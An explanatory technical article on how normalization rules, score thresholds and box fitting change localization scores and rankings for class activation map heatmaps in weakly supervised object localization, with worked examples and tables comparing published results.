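# How thresholds and box fitting affect heatmap localization scores

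## How a heatmap becomes a localization score

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph and returns a label such as "duck" or "snowmobile". The label doesn't show which part of the photograph the network relied on, so researchers use heatmaps to estimate this. A heatmap, also called a score map or saliency map, is a grid of scores over the image that are supposed to be higher where the classifier's evidence for a class lies. There are many methods for computing heatmaps, and researchers often rank them by how well their heatmaps overlap a box or outline that a person drew around the object.

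A heatmap fades out gradually and has no hard edge, so an evaluator has to turn it into a box before comparing it with the reference box. This takes several small decisions, some of which can change which method ranks first.

### Where the heatmaps come from

The baseline in most comparisons is class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. It applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of small filters. The last of these layers outputs a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that each record where some visual pattern occurs. The network pools each feature map into a single number and then takes a weighted sum of those numbers to get its score for a class. CAM uses the same weights but skips the pooling, so the positions survive:

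M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y)

Here fₖ(x, y) is the value of feature map k at one grid position, and wₖ is the learned weight of that map for the class. If two feature maps have the values 3 and 1 at some position, and their weights for "duck" are 0.5 and −0.2, the duck heatmap has the value 1.3 there. The sum of M over all positions is the class score or, if the pooling takes an average, the class score times the number of positions. The grid is coarse (14×14 in the two larger networks that Zhou and colleagues adapted), so the evaluator stretches the heatmap to the size of the image.

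Zhou and colleagues trained these networks only on class labels, yet their best one produced the right class with an acceptable box, within five guesses, for 57% of the validation images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Results like this drew attention to weakly supervised object localization (WSOL), which is locating objects with a model trained only on image-level class labels. WSOL is appealing mostly because drawing boxes takes far more labour than naming what is in a picture.

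CAM has a well-known weakness as a locator. A classifier can often recognise a bird from its head, and the heatmap then covers the head and little else. Five later methods, all of which still use CAM to produce the heatmap, try to spread the evidence over the whole object:

- HaS, from *Hide-and-Seek* by Singh and Lee (2017), hides random patches of each training image, so that the network cannot always rely on the same part.
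- ACoL, from *Adversarial Complementary Learning for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* by Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2018), trains two classifiers side by side and erases from the second one's features whatever region scored highest in the first.
- SPG, from *Self-produced Guidance for Weakly-supervised Object Localization* by Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2018), trains the network with rough foreground and background masks cut from its own heatmaps.
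- ADL, from *Attention-based Dropout Layer for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* by Choe and Shim (2019), blanks out the most active region of the internal feature maps on a random share of training steps.
- CutMix, from *CutMix* by Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area.

### From a grid of scores to a hit or a miss

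In a toy example of the scoring procedure, the object fills the central 6×6 square of a 10×10-pixel image, and two heatmaps, A and B, consist of concentric squares.

| Part of the image | Pixels | Object? | Heatmap A | Heatmap B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central 2×2 | 4 | yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rest of the 4×4 | 12 | yes | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Rest of the 6×6 | 20 | yes | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Rest of the 8×8 | 28 | no | 0.10 | 0.25 |
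| Everything else | 36 | no | 0 | 0 |

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) formalised the procedure below in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, which re-examines CAM and the five methods above. Every step has alternatives in published work.

The evaluator first normalizes each heatmap by rescaling its values, usually to the range 0 to 1. Raw scores differ so much between images that, without this step, a single cut-off would keep nearly everything in one image and almost nothing in the next. Heatmaps A and B already run from 0 to 1, so normalization doesn't change them.

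The next step is to apply the score threshold, τ, which counts every pixel with a value of at least τ as part of the object. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at 20% of the heatmap's maximum, or τ = 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale. Heatmap A then loses its 0.15 ring and keeps its values of 1.0 and 0.5, which fill the central 4×4 square (16 pixels). Heatmap B keeps everything down to 0.25, which fills the central 8×8 square (64 pixels).

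In a real photograph, the pixels that pass the threshold often form several separate patches, such as one on a bird's head and another on a branch. The evaluator groups touching pixels into connected regions, picks the largest and fits the smallest upright rectangle that contains it. In the toy case, each heatmap leaves a single square patch, so the box matches the patch exactly.

The evaluator then compares this box with the human one by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Heatmap A's box lies entirely inside the object. The two share 16 pixels and together cover 36, so the IoU is 16/36, or 0.44. Heatmap B's box contains the whole object and some background. The two share 36 pixels and together cover 64, so the IoU is 36/64, or 0.56. IoU penalizes both the 20 object pixels that A's box leaves out and the 28 background pixels that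 B's box includes.

Finally, the evaluator applies the overlap cut-off, δ, the IoU a box must reach to count as a hit. The usual value is 0.5, which makes heatmap A a miss and heatmap B a hit. The score for a whole test set is the share of its N images that are hits:

BoxAcc(τ, δ) = (1/N) Σₙ 1[IoU(boxₙ(τ), Bₙ) ≥ δ]

Here boxₙ(τ) is the box fitted to the heatmap of image n, Bₙ is the human box, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If an image has several human boxes because it shows several ducks, the fitted box only needs to match one of them.

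If the toy image were the entire test set, heatmap A would score 0% and heatmap B 100%, although their IoUs differ by only 0.12. Averaging over thousands of images smooths this out to some degree, but each image still counts only as a hit or a miss. Heatmap B also scores higher even though heatmap A has a higher value on every object pixel than on any background pixel. Heatmap B has the same value, 0.25, on the outer ring of the object and on the ring of background around it, so no threshold can separate the two rings.

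### Counting the class label, or not

A classifier yields a different heatmap for each class it knows, so scoring also requires choosing which heatmap to use. Singh and Lee describe the two usual choices. GT-known localization accuracy uses the heatmap of the true class ("GT" stands for ground truth), whatever the classifier predicted, and counts an image if the box is a hit. Top-1 localization accuracy uses the heatmap of the class the classifier ranked first, and counts an image only if that class is correct and the box is a hit. Top-1 can therefore never exceed GT-known. A looser variant, Top-5, gives the classifier five guesses. The survey *Weakly Supervised Object Localization and Detection* (2021) lists these three as the commonly used measures.

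GT-known and Top-1 accuracy can rank the same models differently. Choe and Shim varied how often ADL blanks out the most active region while training on bird photographs. Blanking it at every step gave a GT-known accuracy of 72.43% and a Top-1 accuracy of 44.11%, while blanking it half the time gave 71.51% and 49.33%. Blanking at every step therefore scored about one point higher on GT-known but five points lower on Top-1. Top-1 was lower because always hiding the most distinctive part of the bird during training reduced the network's accuracy at classifying species to 57.37%, compared with 64.93% when it was hidden half the time.

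In that 2019 paper, Choe and Shim called Top-1 the most appropriate measure of overall localization performance, in line with the ImageNet competition. A year later, both were among the researchers who argued the opposite in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, because Top-1 mixes classification with localization and a better classifier can raise it without improving the heatmaps. The two abilities can differ widely. When the team chose training settings purely for localization, classification accuracy on the bird photographs ranged from 26.8% to 74.5%, according to the paper's supplement. Top-1 still makes sense for someone who wants to deploy a complete system, since the system won't be given the true class. GT-known seems the better choice for judging heatmaps.

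The distinction matters for reading published results, many of which are in Top-1. Choe and colleagues cite reported progress on ImageNet from 43.6% with CAM to 48.7% with ADL, but the two scores come from different networks. Choe and Shim list CAM at 46.29% on the newer network used for the ADL score, so about half of the apparent gain came with the change of network.

### The test images

Three datasets recur in this work. The version of ImageNet that most of it uses has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' own account, one paid worker drew each box, a second checked it and a third checked that every instance of the object had one. The organisers told workers to draw the smallest box containing all visible parts of the object and not to guess at hidden parts. They also discarded the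 3.5% of images in which instances were too hard to separate, such as bunches of bananas. Because the official test labels are not public, WSOL papers usually report results on the validation set. Choe and colleagues give its size as 10,000 images, but the organisers count 50,000, or 50 per class.

CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, 5,994 for training and 5,794 for testing. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, supplied a box for every image and used crowd workers to filter the annotations. Telling one raven from another may depend on the colour of the neck, which makes CUB a hard test for any method whose heatmap highlights the most distinctive part. Caltech (2011) warns that some CUB images also appear in ImageNet, and WSOL methods usually start from a network already trained on ImageNet. Such a network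 may therefore have been trained on some of the test images, though without their boxes.

ImageNet and CUB remain the two standard datasets. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) used both in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*.

OpenImages differs in having masks, which trace an object's outline pixel by pixel. Benenson, Popov and Ferrari (2019), in *Large-scale interactive object segmentation with human annotators*, produced masks for 2.5 million objects by having people work with a segmentation model. Choe and colleagues built a WSOL benchmark from this collection. They dropped the images with more than one label, about a third of the total, and kept 100 classes with 5,000 test images. They also excluded from scoring any area where annotators had drawn one box around a crowd of objects, such as a full bookshelf. With a mask, an evaluator can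 compare the heatmap with the object directly, without fitting a box.

### Overlap and what the classifier used

A high score on any of these datasets shows that a heatmap lands on the object, but does not by itself show that the classifier used those pixels. As a control, Choe and colleagues used a round blob at the centre of every image as the heatmap. At its best threshold, the blob was a hit on 52.5% of the ImageNet test images and 59.7% of the CUB ones. Under the same scoring, CAM's hit rates, averaged over three networks, were 63.5% and 68.8%. A heatmap that contains no information about any classifier can therefore achieve most of CAM's hit rate, presumably because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and fill a fair part of the frame with it.

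A heatmap can also score poorly on localization while accurately showing what the classifier used. Choe and Shim describe a network trained with ADL whose heatmap for "snowmobile" spread over the snow and the trees. They say the network had learned to use the background because snowmobiles so often appear with snow. They present the case as a failure, which it is for locating snowmobiles, but the heatmap appears to have described the classifier correctly. A heatmap that covered only the vehicle would have scored better but misrepresented the classifier.

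The ImageNet organisers added localization to their competition in 2011 to test whether algorithms had learned the look of the object and not just its surroundings. That is worth testing, but the score depends on both the classifier and the heatmap. When a box misses, we can't tell from the IoU whether the heatmap is misleading or accurately shows that the classifier relies on the background. CAM does have some support as an account of the classifier because its values add up to the class score, but this follows from the algebra and doesn't depend on the IoU.

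## Rescaling each heatmap before thresholding

Evaluators normalize CAM heatmaps because their raw values differ too much between images to share one threshold, τ. In *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) observe that a heatmap's lowest value is usually negative and that its highest can be a small or a large positive number. The usual normalization rules subtract one number from the whole heatmap and divide by another, so the pixels keep their order. If an evaluator could choose a separate τ for each image, every rule would allow the same boxes. The rules lead to different scores only because the images share a τ, and searching for the best shared τ doesn't remove the difference.

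Rescaling also removes differences in overall strength between heatmaps. Each heatmap then has a pixel at 1, so the evaluator draws a box in every image, even one where the classifier found almost no evidence for the class. This does little harm in WSOL, where every test image contains the object. It matters more in segmentation, where the values are often probabilities and some images are empty. Pang and Zhao (2026), in *From Formulas to Protocols*, scored four types of synthetic prediction, without rescaling, on 300 masks, a fifth of them empty. Predictions with sharp outlines but low confidence ranked last of the four at a cut-off of 0.5 and first at 0.25. Whether low confidence should count as an error depends on the task.

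### Four rules

In the table below, M is the raw heatmap, max and min are its highest and lowest values, P₉₀ is its 90th percentile, and Pₚ is its pth percentile, where the evaluator chooses p. Thresholding the rescaled heatmap at τ is equivalent to thresholding the raw one at the value in the third column.

| Rule | Rescaled heatmap | Equivalent raw cut-off | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | M / max | τ · max | How far values fall below 0 |
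| Min-max | (M − min) / (max − min) | min + τ(max − min) | Neither extreme |
| PaS | (M − min) / (P₉₀ − min) | min + τ(P₉₀ − min) | How high the top tenth of values rises |
| IVR | (M − Pₚ) / (max − Pₚ) | Pₚ + τ(max − Pₚ) | How low the bottom p% of values falls |

The original CAM threshold of 20% of the peak uses max normalization, which divides each heatmap by its highest value. Negative values stay negative, so they can't pass any positive threshold. Min-max normalization maps the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1, so a single extreme pixel at either end can move the cut-off.

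In *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Bae, Noh and Kim (2020) proposed "percentile as a standard for thresholding" (PaS), which bases the threshold on a percentile of the heatmap's values instead of the maximum. They considered the maximum unreliable because, in some images, the strongest responses of many feature maps overlap on one small spot, such as an animal's face. The peak is then much higher than the values on the rest of the object, and a threshold set as a fraction of the peak keeps little besides that spot. In a pair of example images, a threshold based on the maximum kept about 23% of the pixels in one and 40% in the other, while one based on the 90th percentile kept about 35% in both. Bae and colleagues considered only percentiles from 80 upwards, because in an image with a small object even the 80th percentile can be close to zero.

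Their paper defines the raw cut-off as 0.35 · P₉₀, without subtracting the minimum, but according to Kim and colleagues, the released code subtracts it. The table gives the code's version, which Kim and colleagues tested.

Kim and colleagues proposed inferior value removal (IVR), which replaces the minimum in the min-max formula with the p-th percentile of the pixel values, so that a few very low pixels can't affect how the rest are scaled. Setting p to 0 makes IVR identical to min-max normalization.

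There has never been a standard way to rescale heatmaps. Choe, Oh and colleagues compared the rescaling described in earlier papers with the rescaling in the code in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), the extended journal version of their re-examination of WSOL. CAM and HaS used max normalization. The code for ACoL, SPG, ADL and CutMix used min-max normalization, although the ACoL and CutMix papers describe max normalization. Someone who reimplemented CutMix from the paper could therefore get different boxes from someone who ran the code on the same heatmaps.

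Recent work on heatmaps as explanations also varies in how it rescales scores. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark that covers several kinds of heatmap, takes the absolute value of every score and then applies min-max. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses max-abs normalization for some of its measures, which divides by the largest absolute value. Unlike the four rules, taking the absolute value of every score changes the order of the pixels. A pixel at −0.5, which counted against the class, ends up with the same score as a peak of 0.5.

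### What one low pixel can do

Suppose two photographs produce almost the same heatmap. In both, the background is at 0.05, the faint edge of the object at 0.15 and the peak at 0.5. The lowest value in the "plain" image is 0, while the "pitted" image has one background pixel at −0.5.

| Part of the image | Raw value | Min-max, plain | Min-max, pitted | Max, either image | IVR, either image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
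| Background | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Edge of the object | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Peak | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The plain image needs a min-max threshold τ between 0.1 and 0.3 to keep the whole object and none of the background, while the pitted image needs one between 0.55 and 0.65, so no single value suits both. At τ = 0.2, the raw cut-off in the pitted image is −0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = −0.3, so every pixel except the stray one passes and the box fills the frame. A τ of 0.6 works for the pitted image, but it raises the raw cut-off in the plain image to 0.3, which removes the object's edge.

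Under max normalization, τ = 0.2 works for both images because the stray pixel doesn't enter the formula. IVR also works, with any τ up to 0.22, if the chosen percentile falls in the background. PaS may help, but not if the peak fills more than a tenth of the image, because the 90th percentile then equals the maximum and PaS gives the same values as min-max.

The min-max cut-off can also be written as (1 − τ) · min + τ · max. At τ = 0.2, a change in the minimum moves the cut-off four times as far as an equal change in the maximum. It usually makes sense for the cut-off to follow the maximum, since the rest of an object tends to score higher when its peak does. But a stray low pixel can also shift the cut-off by lowering the minimum, even though it carries no information about where the object is.

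Real heatmaps have such pits. Kim and colleagues plotted the minimum and maximum of every test heatmap for HaS on the CUB bird photographs, using the VGG16 network, and marked which images were hits at an overlap cut-off of 0.7. Under min-max normalization, almost every image with a minimum below −0.07 was a miss. Many more images were hits under max normalization. The maximum seemed to make little difference, even though maxima vary far more than minima. For CAM on the same network, the standard deviation of the maxima was about 11 times that of the minima on CUB and 12 times on ImageNet.

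### How the rankings change

To see how much this matters for comparisons, Kim and colleagues scored CAM and the five later methods under all four rules. They used the training settings that Choe and colleagues had found for each method on three networks (VGG16, InceptionV3 and ResNet50). They scored the methods on ImageNet and CUB with MaxBoxAccV2, which is the average of the hit rates at three overlap cut-offs (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7), using the best shared τ for each cut-off. Because τ is optimized, a rule can't gain simply because a fixed threshold happens to suit it. The table shows the means over the three networks, in percent.

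| Method | ImageNet: min-max | Max | PaS | IVR | CUB: min-max | Max | PaS | IVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 62.36 | 63.50 | 63.57 | 64.18 | 61.13 | 62.37 | 60.23 | 64.29 |
| HaS | 62.57 | 63.62 | 63.72 | 64.08 | 60.58 | 65.37 | 58.09 | 67.85 |
| ACoL | 61.14 | 60.95 | 61.51 | 61.55 | 59.99 | 59.68 | 59.90 | 61.78 |
| SPG | 62.15 | 63.04 | 63.16 | 63.65 | 57.52 | 59.24 | 56.17 | 61.73 |
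| ADL | 61.65 | 63.56 | 62.55 | 64.26 | 61.14 | 63.40 | 59.65 | 63.94 |
| CutMix | 62.20 | 63.39 | 63.30 | 63.84 | 60.83 | 64.14 | 59.90 | 66.80 |

On ImageNet, replacing min-max with IVR moves ADL from fifth of six to first (61.65 to 64.26). Its lead is weak, because it finishes only 0.08 points above CAM, or eight hits per 10,000 images, and the table has no error bars. ADL beats CAM by 2.2 points on VGG16 but loses to it on the other two networks. Switching from min-max to IVR adds 1.8 points to CAM with the same classifier, which is more than the 1.4 points between the best and worst methods under min-max.

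The change on CUB is harder to dismiss. HaS goes from fourth to first (60.58 to 67.85) and is 3.6 points above CAM. It also comes first under plain max normalization, so its lead doesn't depend on IVR. Its advantage under IVR comes from VGG16 and ResNet50, where it is 6.5 and 4.4 points ahead of CAM. On InceptionV3 the two are about level. Kim and colleagues think later methods help more on CUB because features that all birds share don't help much in telling species apart, so an ordinary classifier tends to make little use of them.

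The text of the paper doesn't always match this table. According to the text, CAM leads on ImageNet under min-max normalization and ADL leads under max normalization, but HaS has the highest mean in both columns. The paper's conclusion that all five later methods improve on CAM on CUB also doesn't hold under IVR, where only HaS and CutMix do.

Relative to min-max, PaS raises the scores of all six methods on ImageNet and lowers all six on CUB. The CUB result is surprising because Bae and colleagues reported a large gain there. With CAM on VGG16, replacing the maximum with the 90th percentile raised GT-known accuracy from 53.68% to 65.90%. But they fixed the threshold in advance. If that threshold was too strict for bird photographs, a rule that lowered it would have helped even if it did not make the images more consistent with one another. That advantage disappears once every rule gets its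 own best τ. This is probably the main reason the results disagree, although the two groups also used different training settings.

### IVR has a setting of its own

Max and min-max normalization have no parameters to tune, but IVR needs a value for p. Kim and colleagues chose it on a held-out set of images with human-drawn boxes, separate from the test set. This set has 10 images per class for ImageNet (10,000 in total) and 5 per class for CUB (1,000 in total).

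For VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, the best percentiles were 25, 30 and 35 on ImageNet and 45, 60 and 60 on CUB. On CUB the values at these percentiles were all positive, so the rule discarded weak positive evidence as well as pits. But if a bird fills more than 40% of the frame, the 60th percentile can fall on the bird. The faint edge in the worked example would then get a rescaled value of 0, and any positive threshold would remove it.

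The comparison between IVR and min-max is therefore not quite even. Min-max is IVR with p = 0, so tuning p can't make CAM worse on the split used for tuning. The gains in the table are still informative because they come from separate test images. Kim and colleagues also chose p using CAM alone and then applied it to the other five methods, so the rise of HaS and ADL doesn't come from fitting p to either method. But IVR uses box labels that max normalization doesn't need, and it would need new ones for a new dataset or network.

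### Clamping negative weights

The low pixels mostly come from the classifier's negative weights. A feature map with a negative weight lowers the heatmap wherever it responds. Bae and colleagues found that the regions where these maps respond overlap the human boxes about as much as those of positively weighted maps, though ideally they would fall on the background. For example, a feature map that responds to cats' bodies may have a negative weight for "dog" and still respond to a dog's body, making it darker in the dog heatmap.

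Their remedy is negative weight clamping, which sets all negative weights to zero before computing the heatmap:

M(x, y) = Σₖ max(wₖ, 0) fₖ(x, y)

In the earlier duck example, with feature values of 3 and 1 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, clamping raises the heatmap from 1.3 to 1.5. The feature maps contain no negative values, so a clamped heatmap has none either, and the deep pits disappear.

This changes which normalization comes out best. These are CAM's mean scores from Kim and colleagues with and without clamping:

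| Rule | ImageNet | ImageNet, clamped | CUB | CUB, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 62.36 | 63.17 | 61.13 | 66.85 |
| Max | 63.50 | 62.83 | 62.37 | 66.54 |
| PaS | 63.57 | 64.68 | 60.23 | 65.68 |
| IVR | 64.18 | 63.94 | 64.29 | 67.45 |

With clamping, max normalization loses its advantage over min-max, as one would expect if that advantage came from ignoring negative values. PaS now gives the highest ImageNet mean for all six methods. (According to the paper's text, IVR beats PaS for ACoL and SPG, but PaS is higher in the table.) Clamping removes the low outliers, so the main remaining problem may be the high ones that worried Bae and colleagues. On CUB, IVR is still best for all six methods.

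Clamping also changes the ranking of the methods. Under IVR on CUB, SPG ranks last without clamping, at 61.73, and third with it, at 70.14. Tuning may explain some of this, because Kim and colleagues chose p separately for each method in the clamped experiments.

Clamping removes the evidence against the class, so the heatmap no longer adds up to the class score. This is a drawback when the heatmap is meant to explain the classifier.

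There is some doubt about what the signs mean. Oh and Noh (2025) point out in *Beyond Softmax* that most classifiers turn class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 0.3 to one feature map's weight for every class therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but in the duck example it changes the weight of −0.2 to 0.1 and raises the heatmap value from 1.3 to 1.6. The zero point is partly arbitrary, which is a problem for both clamping and max normalization.

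They train a second output layer that scores each class separately, so that the sign of a weight has a definite meaning, and clamp its negative weights. On ImageNet with ResNet50, this raised CAM's MaxBoxAccV2 from 63.53 to 64.73. Without clamping, the new layer reached only 55.78. Kim and colleagues clamped the ordinary classifier's weights under min-max on the same network, which raised the score from 63.65 to 64.77. The two results for VGG16 are just as close (60.25 and 60.28), and the new layer is clearly better only on InceptionV3, by about half a point. These are separate experiments, but they suggest that clamping accounts for most of the improvement in localization.

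### The rerun with max normalization

Choe and colleagues had used min-max normalization in their main re-evaluation, which found no real progress since CAM. Given the results on CUB, that finding could have been a side effect of the rule. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* includes a rerun with max normalization. Averaged over ImageNet, CUB and OpenImages, CutMix scored 0.2 points above CAM, and the others scored below it: SPG by 0.4, HaS by 0.9, ADL by 1.6 and ACoL by 5.4. Under min-max, CutMix had been second to CAM, 0.5 points behind. The other four methods kept their order, and Choe and colleagues concluded that the later methods still offered no significant improvement.

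On ImageNet alone, the order was less stable. ADL rose from fifth to first, 0.1 points above CAM, which is consistent with the small differences between methods there. HaS dropped from first to fifth, 1.1 points below CAM. This is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues, who report HaS slightly above CAM under the same rule. The two papers' ImageNet scores agree to within about 0.1 points for all six methods under min-max normalization, and for CAM under max normalization. But for HaS under max normalization, Kim and colleagues report a mean of 63.6, compared with 62.4 in the other paper. Neither paper explains this gap, which is larger than most of the differences between methods on ImageNet.

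The two papers' results on CUB agree in direction, even though the rerun compared heatmaps with masks pixel by pixel instead of using boxes. All five later methods scored below CAM on average under min-max normalization. Under max normalization, CutMix scored 1.1 points above CAM, HaS 0.5 and SPG 0.2. These leads are smaller than the ones Kim and colleagues found with boxes, where HaS was 3.0 points above CAM and CutMix was 1.8 points above it.

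## Rules for choosing the score threshold

After normalizing the heatmaps, an evaluator has to choose the score threshold, τ. Many papers set it to a fixed fraction of the heatmap's peak. Others calculate it from the average, total or spread of the values, and some search for a separate τ for each image. These rules can produce quite different boxes from the same heatmap.

### The rules and what they ignore

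In the table below, M is the heatmap after any rescaling. The last column lists changes to the heatmap's values that don't affect which pixels pass the threshold.

| Rule | Threshold τ | Changes that don't affect the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the maximum | c · max(M) | Multiplying all values by a positive number |
| Multiple of the mean | α · mean(M) | Multiplying all values by a positive number |
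| Share of the energy | The highest τ at which the passing pixels hold at least a share e of the heatmap's total | Multiplying all values by a positive number |
| Percentile | The q-th percentile of M | Anything that keeps the pixels in the same order |
| Otsu's method | The τ that minimizes w₀σ₀² + w₁σ₁² | Multiplying by a positive number or adding a constant |
| Per-image search | The τ that scores best on that image | Anything that keeps the pixels in the same order, if the search tries every value |

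Min-max normalization removes any added constant, so evaluators who apply it first make the top three rules insensitive to that as well.

The best-known fraction of the maximum is 20%, which Zhou and colleagues used for CAM. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which extends CAM to more kinds of network by calculating the weights from gradients, used 15%. Bae and colleagues pointed out that one small bright spot can raise τ too far. A bright background makes τ too low. If the background is at 25% of the peak, a 20% threshold keeps the whole image.

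A small change in the threshold can remove a method from a comparison. *Morphology-Enhanced CAM-Guided SAM for weakly supervised Breast Lesion Segmentation* (2023) compared five kinds of heatmap by thresholding each at a grey level of 200, about 78% of the usual maximum of 255. At a level of 210, or 82%, Grad-CAM could no longer segment the lesions, so the comparison at that level covered only the other four.

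*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) set the threshold τ to α times the heatmap's mean. One bright spot barely changes the mean, since it averages every pixel, but the mean depends on the size of the object. If a perfect heatmap is 1 on the object and 0 everywhere else, its mean is the share of the image that the object fills. With α = 5, the best value for gradient heatmaps in that paper, τ is 0.5 for an object that fills 10% of the image, and the mask is correct. For an object that fills 30%, τ is 1.5 and no pixel passes.

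The energy rule selects pixels from the highest value down until they hold a chosen share of the heatmap's total. A higher share gives a larger mask, whereas raising c or α gives a smaller one. The rule needs non-negative values, and it works poorly when the background is weak but widespread. If an object fills a tenth of the image at a value of 1 and the background is at 0.1, the background holds 47% of the energy. A share of 50% selects exactly the object, but a share of 60% includes the background too.

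A percentile threshold keeps the same number of pixels in every image, apart from ties. It looks only at the order of the pixels, so the choice of normalization usually doesn't matter. The drawback is that it gives every object the same area. If the rule keeps the top 20% of pixels and the object fills 5% of the image, the IoU between mask and object can't exceed 0.25. The mask can reach an IoU of 0.5 only if the object fills between 10% and 40% of the image. (PaS, from the previous section, doesn't have this limit, because the number of pixels above a fraction of the 90th percentile's value can vary.)

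Wang and Farrahi (2023), in *Cascade Learning Localises Discriminant Features in Visual Scene Classification*, set the threshold at a fixed percentile to compare two ways of training a network. They considered this fair because all the masks cover the same number of pixels. A fixed percentile does keep brighter heatmaps from raising a network's score, but it also ignores whether the heatmaps correctly grow and shrink with the object.

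In an earlier paper, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used percentiles without fixing the area. They worried that a thresholded heatmap would cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so they took the colours of pixels above the 95th percentile as samples of the object and those below the 30th as samples of the background. A colour segmentation program then divided the whole image, and they drew the box around the largest object region. This can recover a dog's body from its head if the fur is the same colour, but presumably works less well for an object with several colours. Their entry in the 2013 ImageNet localization competition had a top-5 error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on boxes.

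Otsu's method chooses the threshold τ that splits the pixels into two groups with values as similar as possible within each group. It minimizes w₀σ₀² + w₁σ₁², where w₀ and w₁ are the shares of pixels below and above τ, and σ₀² and σ₁² are the variances of their values. This is equivalent to maximizing w₀w₁(μ₀ − μ₁)², where μ₀ and μ₁ are the two group means. The method has no setting to tune and works well when the object and the background each have a fairly even brightness. But many heatmaps have three levels: a bright part of the object, a dimmer remainder and a dark background. The method can then put the dimmer part in the background group. The product w₀w₁ is also largest for an even split, which biases the method against very small objects. The method also splits any heatmap that isn't completely uniform, even one that contains only noise.

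In *Winsor-CAM*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Otsu's method to threshold every heatmap in their comparison. They argued that a fixed threshold such as 0.5 assumes heatmap values behave like the output of a sigmoid, a function that squeezes scores into the range 0 to 1, and that this assumption may not be true.

### Heatmaps A and B under five rules

The toy heatmaps from the first section show how much the choice of rule can change the IoU. The object is the central 6×6 square. For each rule, the table gives the square that passes the threshold and its IoU with the object.

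| Rule | Heatmap A | Heatmap B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the maximum | 4×4, IoU 0.44 | 8×8, IoU 0.56 |
| 1 × the mean | 4×4, IoU 0.44 | 8×8, IoU 0.56 |
| 80% of the energy | 6×6, IoU 1.00 | 8×8, IoU 0.56 |
| Top 16% of pixels | 4×4, IoU 0.44 | 4×4, IoU 0.44 |
| Otsu's method | 4×4, IoU 0.44 | 4×4, IoU 0.44 |

B scores higher under two of the rules, A scores higher under one, and they tie under the other two. Otsu's method cuts off the object's outer ring in both heatmaps. For A, the between-class variance that the method maximizes is 0.042 at the 4×4 square and 0.023 at the correct 6×6 square.

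B scores higher than A at a 20% threshold, even though B's box is too large, because B's values fall off more slowly from the peak. B's outer levels pass the threshold, while the object's outer ring in A does not. At a 15% threshold, A's box would match the object exactly.

A method could even score higher just by flattening its heatmaps. Taking the square root of every value in A keeps the pixels in the same order but raises the object's outer ring from 0.15 to 0.39 and the surrounding background from 0.10 to 0.32. Both now pass the 20% threshold, so A gets the same oversized box as B and counts as a hit instead of a miss.

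Something similar may have happened in a well-known comparison from *Grad-CAM++* (2017), which introduced a variant of Grad-CAM and tested both methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. For fairness, the paper applied the same threshold to both. Grad-CAM++ overlapped the objects better, and its lead grew as the threshold rose. The paper presented this as evidence that Grad-CAM's heatmaps generally have lower values on objects. But if one method's values are lower, a shared threshold doesn't treat the two equally. In the toy example, B's lead over A also grows, from 0.12 at a threshold of 0.2 to 0.33 at 0.55. Grad-CAM++ may well locate objects better, but one would expect its lead to grow as a shared threshold rises even if its heatmaps were only brighter.

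### What published papers used

Researchers have never agreed on a threshold. Besides the papers above, *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) used 0.5, and *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2018) used a multiple of the mean. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) tried three rules. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for CNNs on SAR images* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a threshold of 45% to locate ships and aircraft in radar images. Where a paper tuned the threshold separately for several methods, the table gives the value for its own method.

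| Year | Paper | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Simonyan and colleagues | 95th and 30th percentiles, as starting points for a colour segmentation |
| 2015 | Zhou and colleagues (CAM) | 20% of the maximum |
| 2016 | *Grad-CAM* | 15% of the maximum |
| 2016 | *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* | 1.5 × the mean |
| 2017 | Dabkowski and Gal | 0.5 |
| 2017 | Fong and Vedaldi | 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale, 95% of the energy, or 0.5 × the mean |
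| 2018 | Du and colleagues | 1.5 × the mean |
| 2019 | Yun and colleagues (CutMix) | 15% of the maximum |
| 2023 | Wang and Farrahi | A fixed percentile |
| 2025 | Sun and colleagues | 45% of the maximum |
| 2025 | Wall and colleagues (Winsor-CAM) | Otsu's method |

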